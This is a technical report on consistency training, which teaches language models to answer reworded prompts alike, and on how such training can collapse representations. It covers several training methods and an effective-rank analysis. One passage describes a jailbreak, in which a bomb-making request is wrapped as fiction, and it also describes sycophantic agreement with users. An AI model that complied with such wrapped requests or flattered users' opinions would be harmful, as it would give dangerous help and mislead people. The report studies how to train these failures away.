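# Representational collapse and lost sensitivity in language models trained to ignore prompt wording

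## What it means to train a model to ignore how a prompt is worded

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text, the prompt, and continues it. The wording of the prompt affects the continuation, sometimes in ways no user would want, and researchers have tried to train that effect away. They show the model several wordings of one request and push it to treat them alike. The difficulty lies in the phrase "one request", as four prompts show:

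- List three risks of taking ibuprofen every day.
- What are three risks of taking ibuprofen every day?
- I'm fairly sure it's harmless. List three risks of taking ibuprofen every day.
- List a few risks of taking ibuprofen every day.

The plain command and the question ask for the same thing, so a good model should answer them alike. The user's opinion should not change the answer either, because the risks of ibuprofen do not depend on it. But replacing "three" with "a few" does change the request, because an answer with five items satisfies "a few" but not "three". This edit changes no more of the text than turning the command into a question, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the answer should change. The trainer has to decide which edits keep the request the same. In this report, a prompt variant is a changed version of a prompt that the trainer counts as asking the same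 thing.

### Prompt sensitivity and why developers want it gone

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, defines prompt sensitivity as a substantial change in behaviour when equivalent tasks differ in wording, ordering or formatting. GPT-3's results varied widely with the phrasing of the prompt and the order of its examples. Later models depend less on carefully built examples, but their behaviour still changes with phrasing, the requested output format and how a conversation is split into turns.

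Changing how a prompt is worded or formatted can change a model's accuracy substantially. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026), collects measurements from earlier studies. Sclar and colleagues changed only separators, capital letters and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats. Cao and colleagues found a gap of about 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. That model is now old, but *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that commercial frontier models, though better on average, are similarly susceptible to prompt changes.

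Not every behaviour changes when a prompt is reworded, however. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared answers to 262 prompts with answers to paraphrases of them. The prompts described scenes such as rain falling on both an unframed watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. Four models showed no statistically reliable change in how often their answers put the living subject first. This was an easy test, because it covered only one behaviour and used paraphrases that judges had already screened.

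One reason to train a model to ignore prompt wording is that wording affects evaluations. Sadrieh cites work by Mizrahi and colleagues in which a paraphrase changed both models' scores and their ranking. Another reason is that training changes the model itself, whereas a developer who searches for a better prompt, or queries several wordings and combines the answers, has to do so again for each new task or input.

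Safety is another reason to train a model to ignore wording. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) addresses two failures. In sycophancy, a user mentions an opinion on a factual matter and the model wrongly agrees. In a jailbreak, a model that refuses a direct request for help with a bomb complies when the user asks for realistic fiction about building one. In both cases the model already behaves well on the clean prompt (the plain request) but not on the wrapped prompt (the same request with added text that it should ignore), so training only has to extend the good behaviour to the wrapped prompt.

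### The general objective

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the common core of these methods as a single loss, a quantity that training makes as small as possible:

L = E [ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]

Here x is a request, and τ₁ and τ₂ are perturbations, or ways of presenting it. For the ibuprofen request, τ₁ might leave the command unchanged and τ₂ might put the user's opinion before it. The function f gives what has to match, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers or the activations inside the network. The distance d measures the mismatch and is zero when the two values of f are identical. E is the average over requests and pairs of perturbations. A loss of this kind is an invariance objective. Consistency training is any training that uses an invariance objective or teaches a model to repeat on one variant of a request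 what it did on another.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) write in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that changing τ changes the threat that the training addresses, and changing f changes where in the network it acts. The third choice, the distance, has to suit f because probability distributions and vectors need different comparisons.

The formula contains no correct answer, so a model that gave every prompt the same output would bring the loss to zero. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore keep an ordinary training loss alongside the consistency term "to prevent trivial solutions". In this report, an anchor is a safeguard of this kind.

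The formula also has no test of meaning. The loss pulls together whatever the trainer puts into τ. If the trainer pairs "three" with "a few" by mistake, the loss pushes towards agreement exactly as strongly as it does for the command and the question. Pres and colleagues formally distinguish invariance from equivariance. Invariance requires f(g(x)) = f(x), meaning that the output stays the same when the change g is applied to the input. Equivariance requires f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), meaning that the output changes in a prescribed way. Replacing "three" with "five" should lengthen the list by two, so a method that enforces invariance there trains the wrong behaviour.

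Sadrieh uses labels to decide which prompts belong together. Two templates (fixed frames of words into which a training example goes) count as consistent if they assign the same expected response to every example. This is easy to check, but it misses differences in meaning that the labels don't reflect. If the reference answer to the ibuprofen request happened to list three risks, asking for "three" and asking for "a few" would count as consistent.

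*Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (Qiang, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) deliberately includes variants that change a prompt's literal meaning. Some replace a phrase with an oronym, which sounds the same but means something different, such as "I scream" for "ice cream", and keep the original label. This makes sense for a voice assistant, because speech recognisers make such mistakes and the user's request hasn't changed. "Equivalent" prompts in this literature are therefore prompts that should get the same output, which is a judgement about the application.

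### What each method compares

The simplest approach is to write each training example in many templates and fine-tune on all of them with cross-entropy, a loss that is low when the model assigns high probability to the reference answer. This adds no invariance objective. The loss compares each output with its reference and not with the outputs for other variants, so any agreement between variants arises because they share a target. The trainer still has to choose how to order the examples. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) distinguishes between shuffling all templates together, using one template per batch (the group of examples behind one calculation of the loss), and putting every template of an example into the same batch.

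Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning (PPCL), the method of Qiang and colleagues, adds a direct comparison:

L = λ₁ · CE(clean) + λ₂ · CE(perturbed) + λ₃ · JS(clean, perturbed)

The two cross-entropy terms (CE) train the model to give the right answer on both the original utterance and its variant, and the weights λ set the balance between the terms. The original task was to turn a spoken command into a structured one. For example, from "wake me up at five am this week", the model should extract the intent to set an alarm, the time and the date. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's output distributions on the two prompts, which is the average of how far each distribution departs from their midpoint.

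For synonyms and oronyms, Qiang and colleagues compute this at each token of the response (a token is a word or piece of a word) and average over the response. Paraphrases change the length of the utterance, so for those they first average the distributions over all tokens and compare only the averages. This comparison is coarser because averaging discards word order. Two responses with the same words in a different order could have nearly the same average, in which case the consistency term would be close to zero and only the cross-entropy terms would reflect the difference.

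Contrastive Instruction Tuning (CoIN) moves the comparison inside the model. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, take the vector of activations at the last token, after the model has read instruction, input and answer, as the representation h of the whole. They build a partner h⁺ from a paraphrased instruction with the same input and answer, and several opponents h⁻ from the same instruction with a different input and answer. The loss is

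L(contrastive) = −log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/T) / ( exp(sim(h, h⁺)/T) + Σ exp(sim(h, h⁻)/T) ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths, and T is a temperature that sharpens the contrast (Yan and colleagues set it to 0.05). The loss falls when h lies close to its partner and far from its opponents. Opponents from unrelated tasks turned out to be too easy, because models already keep different tasks apart, and this is the reason for reusing the same instruction. But the choice has a gap. The opponents differ in their input, never in a small and meaningful change to the instruction, so nothing in the contrastive term pushes "list three" away from "list a few".

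CoIN also keeps a cross-entropy loss and weights the contrastive term to bring it to the same size. Yan and colleagues describe a constant λ, set to 1000, as the upper bound on this weight, because weighting the contrastive term too heavily harmed the model's ability to generate text. Their printed formula takes the maximum of λ and the scaling ratio, which would make λ a lower bound, so they presumably meant the minimum.

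PPCL and CoIN both need reference answers. Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT) does without them. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, proceed as follows. They give the model the clean prompt and record its answer y. They add a biasing text to the prompt, for instance a remark that one of the options is probably right. Then they fine-tune the model to produce y on the wrapped prompt:

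L(BCT) = −Σ log p( next token of y | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens of y )

With the ibuprofen prompts, the model would answer the plain command, and training would make that same answer more likely when the prompt includes "I'm fairly sure it's harmless." In Chua and colleagues' data, the suggested answer is chosen at random, so it is sometimes correct. They wanted the model's answers to be uncorrelated with the suggestion, and a model trained only on wrong suggestions might learn to contradict the user. Half of the training data is ordinary instructions paired with the model's own answers, to preserve its general ability to follow instructions.

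The target in BCT is the model's own answer to the clean prompt, including any mistakes. If the plain command produced a wrong risk, the training teaches the model to repeat it even when the user states an opinion. The target is also only one of many answers the model could have given. Africa and Mani also call their method BCT, but they match the model's full distribution over next tokens on the clean prompt instead of one sampled text.

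Activation Consistency Training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, leaves the answer out altogether. It works on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of the network reads and adds to, and it does so at each token position, the place of one token in the sequence. The idea comes from an intervention known as activation patching, in which a researcher runs the clean prompt, stores the activations, and writes them over the activations of the wrapped prompt while the model is running. ACT trains the model to reach the patched state by itself:

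L(ACT) = average over layers l and positions t of ‖ h(wrapped)ₗ,ₜ − h₀(clean)ₗ,ₜ ‖²

Here h₀ comes from a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the clean activations stay constant and only the wrapped ones change. Africa and Mani instead describe recomputing the clean activations at every step and blocking the gradient (the signal that adjusts the weights) from flowing through them, so the target can drift.

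Irpan and colleagues first matched activations at every token position, but the model's behaviour diverged. They settled on matching only the longest run of tokens that both prompts share at the end. For the opinion version of the ibuprofen request, this run is the entire command. For the question version, it is only the closing markers, because the full stop has become a question mark. ACT in this form therefore suits added text far better than rewording. However, "List a few risks" and "List three risks" have identical endings from "risks" onwards, so training on them as a pair would pull together activations that may encode whether the number is fixed or loose.

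Gautam and colleagues vary where in the model the match is made. MLP Consistency Training (MLPCT) uses cosine distance to compare the hidden states of the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every position separately. Attention Consistency Training (AttCT) uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on the others. Both methods train only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. Switching the adapters off restores the original model, which provides the clean reference.

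Some methods for rewordings also work without labels. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) takes a majority vote over the model's answers to all variants of a prompt, trains the model on the winning answer as if it were the label, and pulls the representations of minority and low-confidence variants towards those of the confident majority.

### Four costs that can occur separately

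Training a model to ignore prompt wording can damage it in several ways if the training pressure is strong or misdirected, and each kind of damage can occur without the others.

Training a model to ignore how a prompt is worded can make its representations lose dimensions. A representation is a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, and after training, the vectors for different prompts may vary along only a few directions. This is called dimensional collapse, and effective rank is one way to count the directions still in use. Dimensional collapse doesn't necessarily make the model's answers worse. For example, a model that only has to tell "yes" from "no" can do so along a single direction.

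A model that has lost distinctions between prompts shows excessive invariance, which means it treats two inputs the same way although the task requires different outputs. For example, it answers "list a few risks" exactly as it answers "list three risks" or, more seriously, treats a dangerous request like a harmless one that resembles it. Its representations may still spread over as many directions as before, even though the one direction that separated the two inputs is gone.

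Training a model to ignore wording can also narrow its answers. A request for "a few risks" could mean two items or five, and the common side effects or the dangerous ones. A model may still distinguish this request from one for "three risks" but settle on one reading of it, listing the same four items every time. No single answer would look wrong, so the loss would be noticeable only across many answers or to a user who had another reading in mind.

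Lower scores elsewhere, such as in arithmetic or general knowledge, are the easiest side effect to notice and the hardest to attribute, because any fine-tuning can cause them. Irpan and colleagues describe a cause unrelated to invariance, which they call capability staleness, in which training on answers from an older, weaker model makes a newer one less capable. A falling score is therefore only weak evidence of collapse, and a steady score is only weak evidence against it, since a test that asks each question in one wording can't show that the model has started treating "three" and "a few" as the same request.

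## How an invariance loss can make representations collapse

A constant representation brings an invariance loss to zero, as a constant output does. If a model computes the same vector k for every prompt, whether it's the ibuprofen command, a request for a poem or a question about tax law, every distance in the loss is zero. This is the lowest possible loss, because distances can't be negative.

The loss is zero whenever all variants of a request share a vector, even if different requests share that vector too. It is therefore the same for a useful model with one vector per request and a useless model with one vector for everything, so the rest of the training determines which one results. Gradient descent can also easily lower the loss by shrinking all the vectors, without learning which wordings are equivalent. Halving every vector halves every distance, which cuts a squared-distance loss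 to a quarter of its value.

Image-model researchers met this problem before language-model researchers did. In self-supervised learning, they distort each unlabelled image in two ways, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and use an invariance loss to train a network to give both versions similar vectors. In *VICReg*, Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021) tried four versions of their network with this loss and no other safeguard against collapse, and all four collapsed.

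### Complete and dimensional collapse

Collapse is complete when a network maps every input to the same vector. Dimensional collapse is milder, because representations still vary along a few directions. *On Understanding and Mitigating the Dimensional Collapse of Graph Contrastive Learning* (2022), which studies networks that process graphs instead of images, formally defines it as vectors spanning a proper subspace of the space available to them. An example is a set of three-dimensional vectors that all lie in one plane through the origin.

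The definition is all or nothing. If variation along one direction has shrunk to a millionth of its former size, the vectors still span the whole space, although the direction is nearly useless. Effective rank is a graded measure. To compute it, a researcher stacks the representations of many prompts as the rows of a matrix, subtracts the average row, and finds the singular values σ₁, …, σ_Q. Each singular value measures how much the vectors vary along one of Q perpendicular directions. Then

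pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + … + σ_Q)

effective rank = exp( −Σ pₖ ln pₖ )

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares pₖ, and a share of zero adds nothing to it. The effective rank is exactly 4 when four singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and it is close to 1 when one singular value is much larger than the rest.

Because the formula uses shares, the effective rank stays the same as a cloud of vectors contracts evenly towards a single point. The shares become undefined only when the vectors reach that point and all the singular values are zero. A researcher looking for collapse therefore has to record the overall variance as well.

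A low effective rank also doesn't prove that invariance training caused it. *ShiftRAG* (2026) measured four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters used as retrieval encoders, which turn texts into vectors for search. Their token representations were concentrated in fewer directions in the late layers, and models built for both retrieval and generation generally had even lower effective rank there. A layer's effective rank should therefore be compared with that of the same layer in the same model before invariance training.

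### A worked example with two features

A small example shows how dimensional collapse can arise even when a task loss rules out complete collapse. Suppose an encoder describes each prompt by two numbers: its content c₁ (what the user wants) and its register c₂ (how formal the wording is). Across all prompts, both numbers have mean zero and variance one, and they are uncorrelated. The encoder keeps content with weight a and register with weight d, so the representation is

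h = ( a·c₁, d·c₂ )

Two prompts that the trainer labels equivalent have the same content but differ in register, with an expected squared difference of 1. (For two unrelated prompts it would be 2.) The expected squared distance between their representations is therefore d². Every task needs content at full weight, and a share p of tasks also needs register at full weight, such as a request to answer a letter in the tone in which it was written. With λ as the strength of the invariance term, the total loss is

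L = (a − 1)² + p(d − 1)² + λd²

The invariance term doesn't contain a, so the best value is a = 1. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives p(d − 1) + λd = 0, so d = p/(p + λ). The singular values are proportional to a and d, which gives the effective rank. If 2% of tasks need register (p = 0.02), the optimum looks like this:

| λ | Register weight d | Effective rank | Loss on register, (d − 1)² | Total task loss, p(d − 1)² |
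|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.51 | 0.69 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.019 |

At λ = 1 the model has almost stopped representing register, and it does almost as badly on the tasks that need register as it would with no representation of it at all. Those tasks are so rare that the total task loss has risen by only 0.019, so a benchmark with the same mix of tasks would barely show the decline.

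Features that few tasks need are lost first. A feature keeps exactly half its weight when the share of tasks that need it equals λ. At λ = 0.1, a feature that 50% of tasks need keeps a weight of 0.83, one that 2% need keeps 0.17, and one that 0.1% need keeps 0.01.

The amount of rewording matters as much as λ. If the expected squared difference between variants is δ instead of 1, the optimum becomes d = p/(p + λδ), so doubling the squared difference in register lowers d as much as doubling λ. For the same reason, λ values from different methods are not comparable. Irpan and colleagues gave Activation Consistency Training (ACT) a loss weight of 0.0001 and Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT) a weight of 1, and noted that even small gradients on activations can change a model's behaviour a lot.

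The example is a calculated optimum, not a measurement from a language model, and it assumes that later layers read the representation at a fixed scale. If they could adapt, the encoder might shrink register to 0.02 and a later layer might multiply it by 50, which would leave the effective rank at 1.10 but lose no information. A low effective rank therefore shows that a direction is weak, but not that its information is gone. A researcher can check whether the information survives by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to recover the feature from the activations.

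### Dimensional collapse in contrastive learning

Contrastive training pushes different examples apart, but their representations can still collapse along some directions. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*. They trained SimCLR, a contrastive method for images, and examined its 128-dimensional output vectors on held-out images. Some of the singular values had dropped to zero. Different images had different vectors, but vectors can be far apart without using every direction.

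Jing and colleagues derived two causes. The simpler one appears in a network with a single linear layer, z = Wx, in which the distortion adds noise to the input. Under a contrastive loss, the weights change at the rate

dW/dt = WX, with X = Σ₀ − Σ₁

Σ₀ and Σ₁ are weighted measures of how much different examples vary and how much versions of the same example vary, respectively. If X stays fixed, the solution is W(t) = W(0)·exp(Xt). X is positive in directions where examples differ more than versions do, so the weights grow there. Where versions differ more, X is negative and the weights decay exponentially towards zero. Jing and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 16-dimensional inputs and noise in eight of the dimensions. When the noise was strong, singular values of the weight matrix vanished.

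For prompts, this suggests comparing how much variants of the same request differ with how much real requests differ. In the two-feature example, the expected squared difference in register is 2 between unrelated prompts and 1 between variants, so a contrastive loss with equal weighting would preserve register. But suppose a trainer rewrites every request both as street slang and as legal prose, while users' own requests are all moderately informal. Register would then vary more within a request than between requests, and the same loss would suppress it.

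The other cause operates even when the distortions are mild. In a network with two linear layers whose directions have aligned, the k-th singular value of the first layer, σ₁ₖ, grows at the rate

dσ₁ₖ/dt = σ₁ₖ · (σ₂ₖ)² · xₖ

where σ₂ₖ is the matching singular value of the second layer and xₖ is the strength of X in that direction. The second layer follows the same rule with the two values exchanged. If both equal σ, growth is proportional to σ³, so a direction that starts twice as strong grows eight times as fast. Every direction grows, but the ones that started weak fall so far behind that the output is nearly low-rank.

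These derivations concern small linear networks. Jing and colleagues expect strong distortions to cause collapse in nonlinear networks too, but they say what counts as "strong" would depend on more complicated properties of the data and the network. A pretrained language model differs even more from the networks in the derivations, because its training starts from features it has already learned. The theory is a reason to look for collapse in language models and a basis for guessing which directions would collapse first.

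SimCLR's use of a projector in image training bears directly on language models. The projector is a few extra layers that SimCLR places between the representation that later tasks use and the loss, then discards after training. Jing and colleagues found that without a projector, the 2,048-dimensional representation collapsed dimensionally. A linear classifier trained on it reached 51.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, compared with 66.5% when training had used a two-layer projector. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes the same pattern, with collapse after the projector and none before it.

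Jing and colleagues also applied the loss to only part of the representation, without a trained projector, and reached 62.7%. They acknowledged that their theory doesn't fully explain why a nonlinear projector helps. ACT has no comparable buffer between the loss and the representation, since it compares the residual-stream activations that the next layer reads.

### What each anchor protects

Anchors differ in how firmly they rule out the constant answer and in what else they preserve.

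Contrasting examples raise the loss when a model gives every prompt the same vector. If a prompt has one partner and 15 contrasting examples and all 16 vectors are identical, the contrastive loss is ln 16, or about 2.8. It falls close to zero when the contrasting examples are well separated from the prompt. The loss protects only distinctions between a prompt and its contrasting examples. In Contrastive Instruction Tuning (CoIN), for example, it doesn't protect distinctions between different instructions. Contrastive methods for images also tend to need many contrasting examples at once, which, as Bardes and colleagues point out, requires large batches or a stored bank of examples.

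A stop-gradient does not by itself rule out collapse. It treats one of the two vectors as a fixed target during each update, so that only the other moves. But the next update recomputes the target from the changed network, and a constant output still gives zero loss. SimSiam, an image method built on a stop-gradient, also uses a predictor and batch normalisation. The predictor is a small network that guesses one version's vector from the other's, and batch normalisation rescales activations across a batch. When Bardes and colleagues removed the normalisation from SimSiam, accuracy fell from 67.9% to 35.1%. When they also removed the predictor, leaving only the stop-gradient, the network collapsed.

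Africa and Mani's version of ACT also uses a stop-gradient with a moving target, so its consistency term alone doesn't rule out a constant solution. The image result only suggests a risk here, because SimSiam starts from random weights, whereas consistency training starts from a working model.

The VICReg method of Bardes and colleagues penalises collapse directly. For two batches of vectors z and z′, computed from two versions of the same images, it uses three quantities:

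- s, the average squared distance between the two vectors of each image;
- v, the average over all vector entries of max(0, 1 − the entry's standard deviation across the batch);
- c, the sum of the squared covariances between different entries, divided by the number of entries.

The loss is

L = 25s + 25(v + v′) + (c + c′)

where v′ and c′ are the same quantities for the second batch. The term s is the invariance loss. The variance term v rises when an entry has nearly the same value for every image, so it rules out complete collapse. Bardes and colleagues used the standard deviation here because the gradient of the variance itself fades as the vectors come together, just when the penalty needs to act.

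The variance term alone still allows a form of collapse. Every entry in a representation could be a copy of the same number, which could vary across inputs with a standard deviation of 1, and the effective rank would still be 1. The covariance term addresses this by penalising entries that vary together. After 100 passes through the training images, the network collapsed with neither term, reached 57.5% accuracy with the variance term, and reached 68.6% with both. Recent work such as *Radial-VCReg* (2026) still builds on these terms.

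Penalties of this kind keep directions in use, but they don't determine what the directions encode. In the two-feature example, an encoder could replace register with the topic's position in the alphabet. This number differs between requests and stays constant across rewordings, so it would satisfy all three terms. The effective rank would be 2 even though the representation no longer encoded register.

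A task loss does preserve particular distinctions, because merging two prompts with different reference answers makes at least one answer worse. The two-feature example shows that this protection is proportional to how often the training tasks depend on the distinction. The choice of task also matters. Pres and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy a consistency measure by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they want the accompanying objective to reward helpful and specific answers or penalise drift from the pretrained model. They consider it still an open empirical question how much the consistency term reduces the model's ability.

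### What ACT's frozen target leaves unprotected

The version of ACT that Irpan and colleagues introduced is better protected against collapse, because its targets come from a frozen copy of the model. Suppose the trained model gave every wrapped prompt the same vector k. The loss at a given layer and position would be the average of ‖k − h₀(clean)‖² over all clean prompts. This loss is smallest when k is the mean of the clean activations, and it then equals their variance. The variance is above zero as long as the frozen model represents at least two of the clean prompts differently, so a constant solution can't be optimal for a model able to match the targets more closely.

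The targets do nothing to keep different wrappers of the same prompt apart. Let w₁ and w₂ be two wrapped versions of one clean prompt. They have the same target h₀(clean), and by the triangle inequality

‖h(w₁) − h(w₂)‖ ≤ ‖h(w₁) − h₀(clean)‖ + ‖h(w₂) − h₀(clean)‖

As the loss approaches zero, so do both distances on the right, and w₁ and w₂ end up at the same point. This is the intended result if two users ask for three risks of ibuprofen, one after saying "I'm fairly sure it's harmless" and the other after saying "My brother swears by it". It would be harmful if the trainer also used "I have a stomach ulcer" as a wrapper, because all three prompts would have the same activations at the matched positions, even though the ulcer should change the answer.

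The merging applies only at the closing tokens that both prompts share. The wrapper's tokens keep their activations, and the model can still attend to them while it writes the answer. When Irpan and colleagues simulated a perfect match by copying clean activations into the wrapped prompt, Gemma 2 2B still failed to avoid sycophancy in 14% of cases. They suggest that some of these failures were factual errors and in others the model attended to the user's opinion after the copying stopped. So the model can still have access to the information in the wrapper when the loss at the matched positions is zero.

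A researcher could therefore easily miss this kind of collapse. Suppose the researcher measures activations on a thousand different requests, each in one wrapper. If training succeeds perfectly, the activations at the matched positions are identical to the frozen model's activations on the clean requests, so they have the same effective rank. The researcher would see the loss of variation only by comparing many wrappers around a single request.

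### Loss of general features in ordinary fine-tuning

"Representational collapse" has another meaning in the language-model literature that doesn't involve an invariance loss. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the loss of generally useful features when a pretrained model is fine-tuned for a particular task. For example, a model trained only to judge whether film reviews are positive may keep the features it needs for that task but lose others that different tasks would use. This definition doesn't require the representations to become constant or to occupy fewer directions.

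Aghajanyan and colleagues measured collapse with probes rather than by the distance between old and new representations, because adding the same constant to every representation would change the distance without removing any information. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text-encoding model from 2019, on film-review sentiment, froze it, and trained a linear layer on its representations for each of six other language-understanding tasks. On all six, standard fine-tuning gave worse results than the alternatives they tested. Because the experiment compares only fine-tuning methods, it shows which method preserves more information but not how much the original model lost.

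Two further experiments tracked the damage over time. In one, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained the model on sentiment and then on three other tasks in turn, probing for sentiment after each step. With standard fine-tuning, the sentiment probe got worse as the model moved through the tasks. In the other, they trained the model on a cycle of tasks three times and probed each task just before its turn. Their method retained more from one cycle to the next.

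That method, R3F, is an invariance objective. It adds a small amount of random noise to the input's numerical representation and penalises any resulting change in the output distribution, alongside the ordinary task loss. Here an invariance loss reduced representational collapse, in this sense, rather than causing it, probably because the perturbation was so small. The noise had a scale of 0.00001, far smaller than the differences between real sentences, so the model can ignore it without losing any useful distinction. In the analysis of Jing and colleagues, noisy versions of one example would differ less than separate examples do in practically every direction. Rewording a prompt is a much larger change, and it is concentrated in features, such as register, that some tasks need.

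A later method, in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022), ties representations to their pretrained values during fine-tuning. Like ACT, it uses the original model as a reference, but it matches each input to its own old representation, whereas ACT matches a wrapped prompt to the representation of a different prompt. Penalizing changes from an input's own old representation would help in the two-feature example. Adding ρ(d − 1)² to the loss changes the optimum to d = (p + ρ)/(p + ρ + λ). With p = 0.02 and λ = 1, setting ρ to 1 raises the register weight from 0.02 to 0.50 and the effective rank from 1.10 to 1.89. The weight would stay at or above 0.50 however rarely tasks needed register. The penalty also weakens invariance, and keeping every old feature isn't always desirable. The same paper cites a finding that resetting a model's top layers before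 fine-tuning can improve the result.

In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured effective rank in language models over several rounds of ordinary training. They trained the models in turn on general instructions, mathematics, code and refusals of unsafe requests, and ran them on the same 12,000 texts after each stage. In one model family, effective rank as a fraction of the available dimensions fell steadily from 0.74 to 0.58. The score on a new task after a fixed amount of further training fell from 71.0 to 60.7, while the score on each stage's target rose overall from 54.2 to 70.1.

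Liu and colleagues compute effective rank from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values, so weak directions count for less than they would if the singular values were used directly. In the two-feature example with λ = 0.01, their version (before dividing by the number of dimensions) would give 1.85 instead of 1.96. The target score measures whichever skill the model has just practised, so its rise doesn't show progress on a single test. The table gives no error margins, and most of the models have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. On an index that combines several signs of collapse, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored lower than the 1.5-billion one in all four domains tested, so collapse may be less severe in larger models.

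Effective rank fell even though none of the training stages used an invariance loss. A drop after consistency training could therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the invariance loss. To tell which, a researcher needs to compare the model with a copy given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison between each specialised stage and general instruction training on the same number of tokens.

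## What has been measured inside language models trained this way

Researchers have hardly looked for collapse inside language models after consistency training. A limited search found no paper that reports effective rank, probe accuracy or anisotropy (how strongly representations point in a common direction) before and after a language model learned to treat prompt variants alike. The available measurements are less direct and cover how often answers to different variants agree, how far activations move during training, and in which direction. In one experiment, a model's answers also collapsed completely.

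### Collapse without an anchor

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on a model that answers questions about medical images. In early runs, the model was trained only to match its answer distributions across paraphrases of a question. The loss was a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, and it did not include the correct answers. The hope was that training for consistency would lead the model to the right answer. After one pass through the training data, the model answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed. Adding a loss for correct answers prevented this, and the model still became more consistent across paraphrases.

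This is the constant solution that the general objective permits, and it arose here even though the model was pretrained. Pretraining is therefore not enough to prevent it when the loss has no anchor. Yes-or-no questions probably made the constant answer easy to reach. The result covers only outputs, however. A model can say "Yes" to every scan while its hidden states still distinguish a fracture from a healthy bone, and checking whether they do would require a probe.

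*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) measures representational collapse in T-JEPA, a text model from a family that learns by predicting the representation of a missing part of the input. After training became unstable at step 9,340, the average cosine similarity between representations of different sentences rose to nearly 1, the spread of similarities vanished, and effective rank dropped. The same pattern appeared in five separate samples of 100,000 sentences. I-JEPA, the image version, kept a broad range of similarities throughout.

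T-JEPA's collapse can't show how often consistency training has this effect, because T-JEPA isn't a chat model trained on prompt variants. It does suggest that complete collapse would be hard to miss, since a model with nearly the same representation for every sentence could hardly answer questions, but dimensional collapse is easier to overlook.

### The closest before-and-after measurements

Hejabi and colleagues found that Flip-Flop Consistency, which trains a model on variants of a prompt, raised agreement between the answers to different variants by an average of 11.62% across 11 datasets. This result doesn't show how the hidden states changed. Despite its name, the method's "representation alignment" loss compares the probabilities of answer tokens, so it doesn't directly train hidden states to match.

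To detect collapse in the hidden states, a researcher would have to compare different requests as well as variants of one request. The training is meant to make variants more similar, so their greater similarity would be a sign of collapse only if different requests also became more similar. Suppose the similarity between two wordings of the ibuprofen request rises from 0.90 to 0.94. If the similarity between that request and one about paracetamol stays at 0.60, the model has become less sensitive to wording. If that second similarity rises to 0.93, the model has almost stopped distinguishing the two drugs. Average task scores rose in the Flip-Flop Consistency experiments, which rules out complete collapse but not the loss of distinctions that the tasks didn't need.

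*ShiftRAG* compares effective rank directly and reports stronger late-layer collapse in some models, including GritLM, a retrieval model built on Mistral-7B. Retrieval training, like consistency training, usually pulls the representations of matching texts together. But its aim is different, and the comparison has no control with ordinary fine-tuning.

The right control also depends on the training data. Liu and colleagues trained models in stages without an invariance loss, and anisotropy in one model family rose from 0.08 to 0.19. It rose from 0.15 to 0.19 during the last stage, which taught refusals. Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT) against jailbreaks also trains a model on refusals, so if anisotropy rose after BCT, the cause could be the refusals rather than the invariance. A fair control would be a copy of the model trained to give the same refusals to the clean prompts.

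Liu and colleagues compute average cosine similarity before and after subtracting the mean representation. Subtracting the mean matters because adding the same large vector to every representation pushes all the similarities towards 1 without changing the differences between prompts.

### ACT's patching test and its unstable first version

Before training any model with Activation Consistency Training (ACT), Irpan and colleagues used activation patching to test whether matching activations would help. When they copied in clean activations at every layer and prompt position, Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying. Copying at layer 20 alone raised the figure to only 65%.

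Actual ACT training brought the same model to 64%, far short of 86%. Some of this gap is by design, because the final version of ACT matches only the closing tokens that both prompts share. Incomplete matching at those tokens may also contribute. Incomplete matching matters for collapse because the argument that ACT merges different wrappers of the same prompt holds only as the loss approaches zero, and Irpan and colleagues don't report how close it came.

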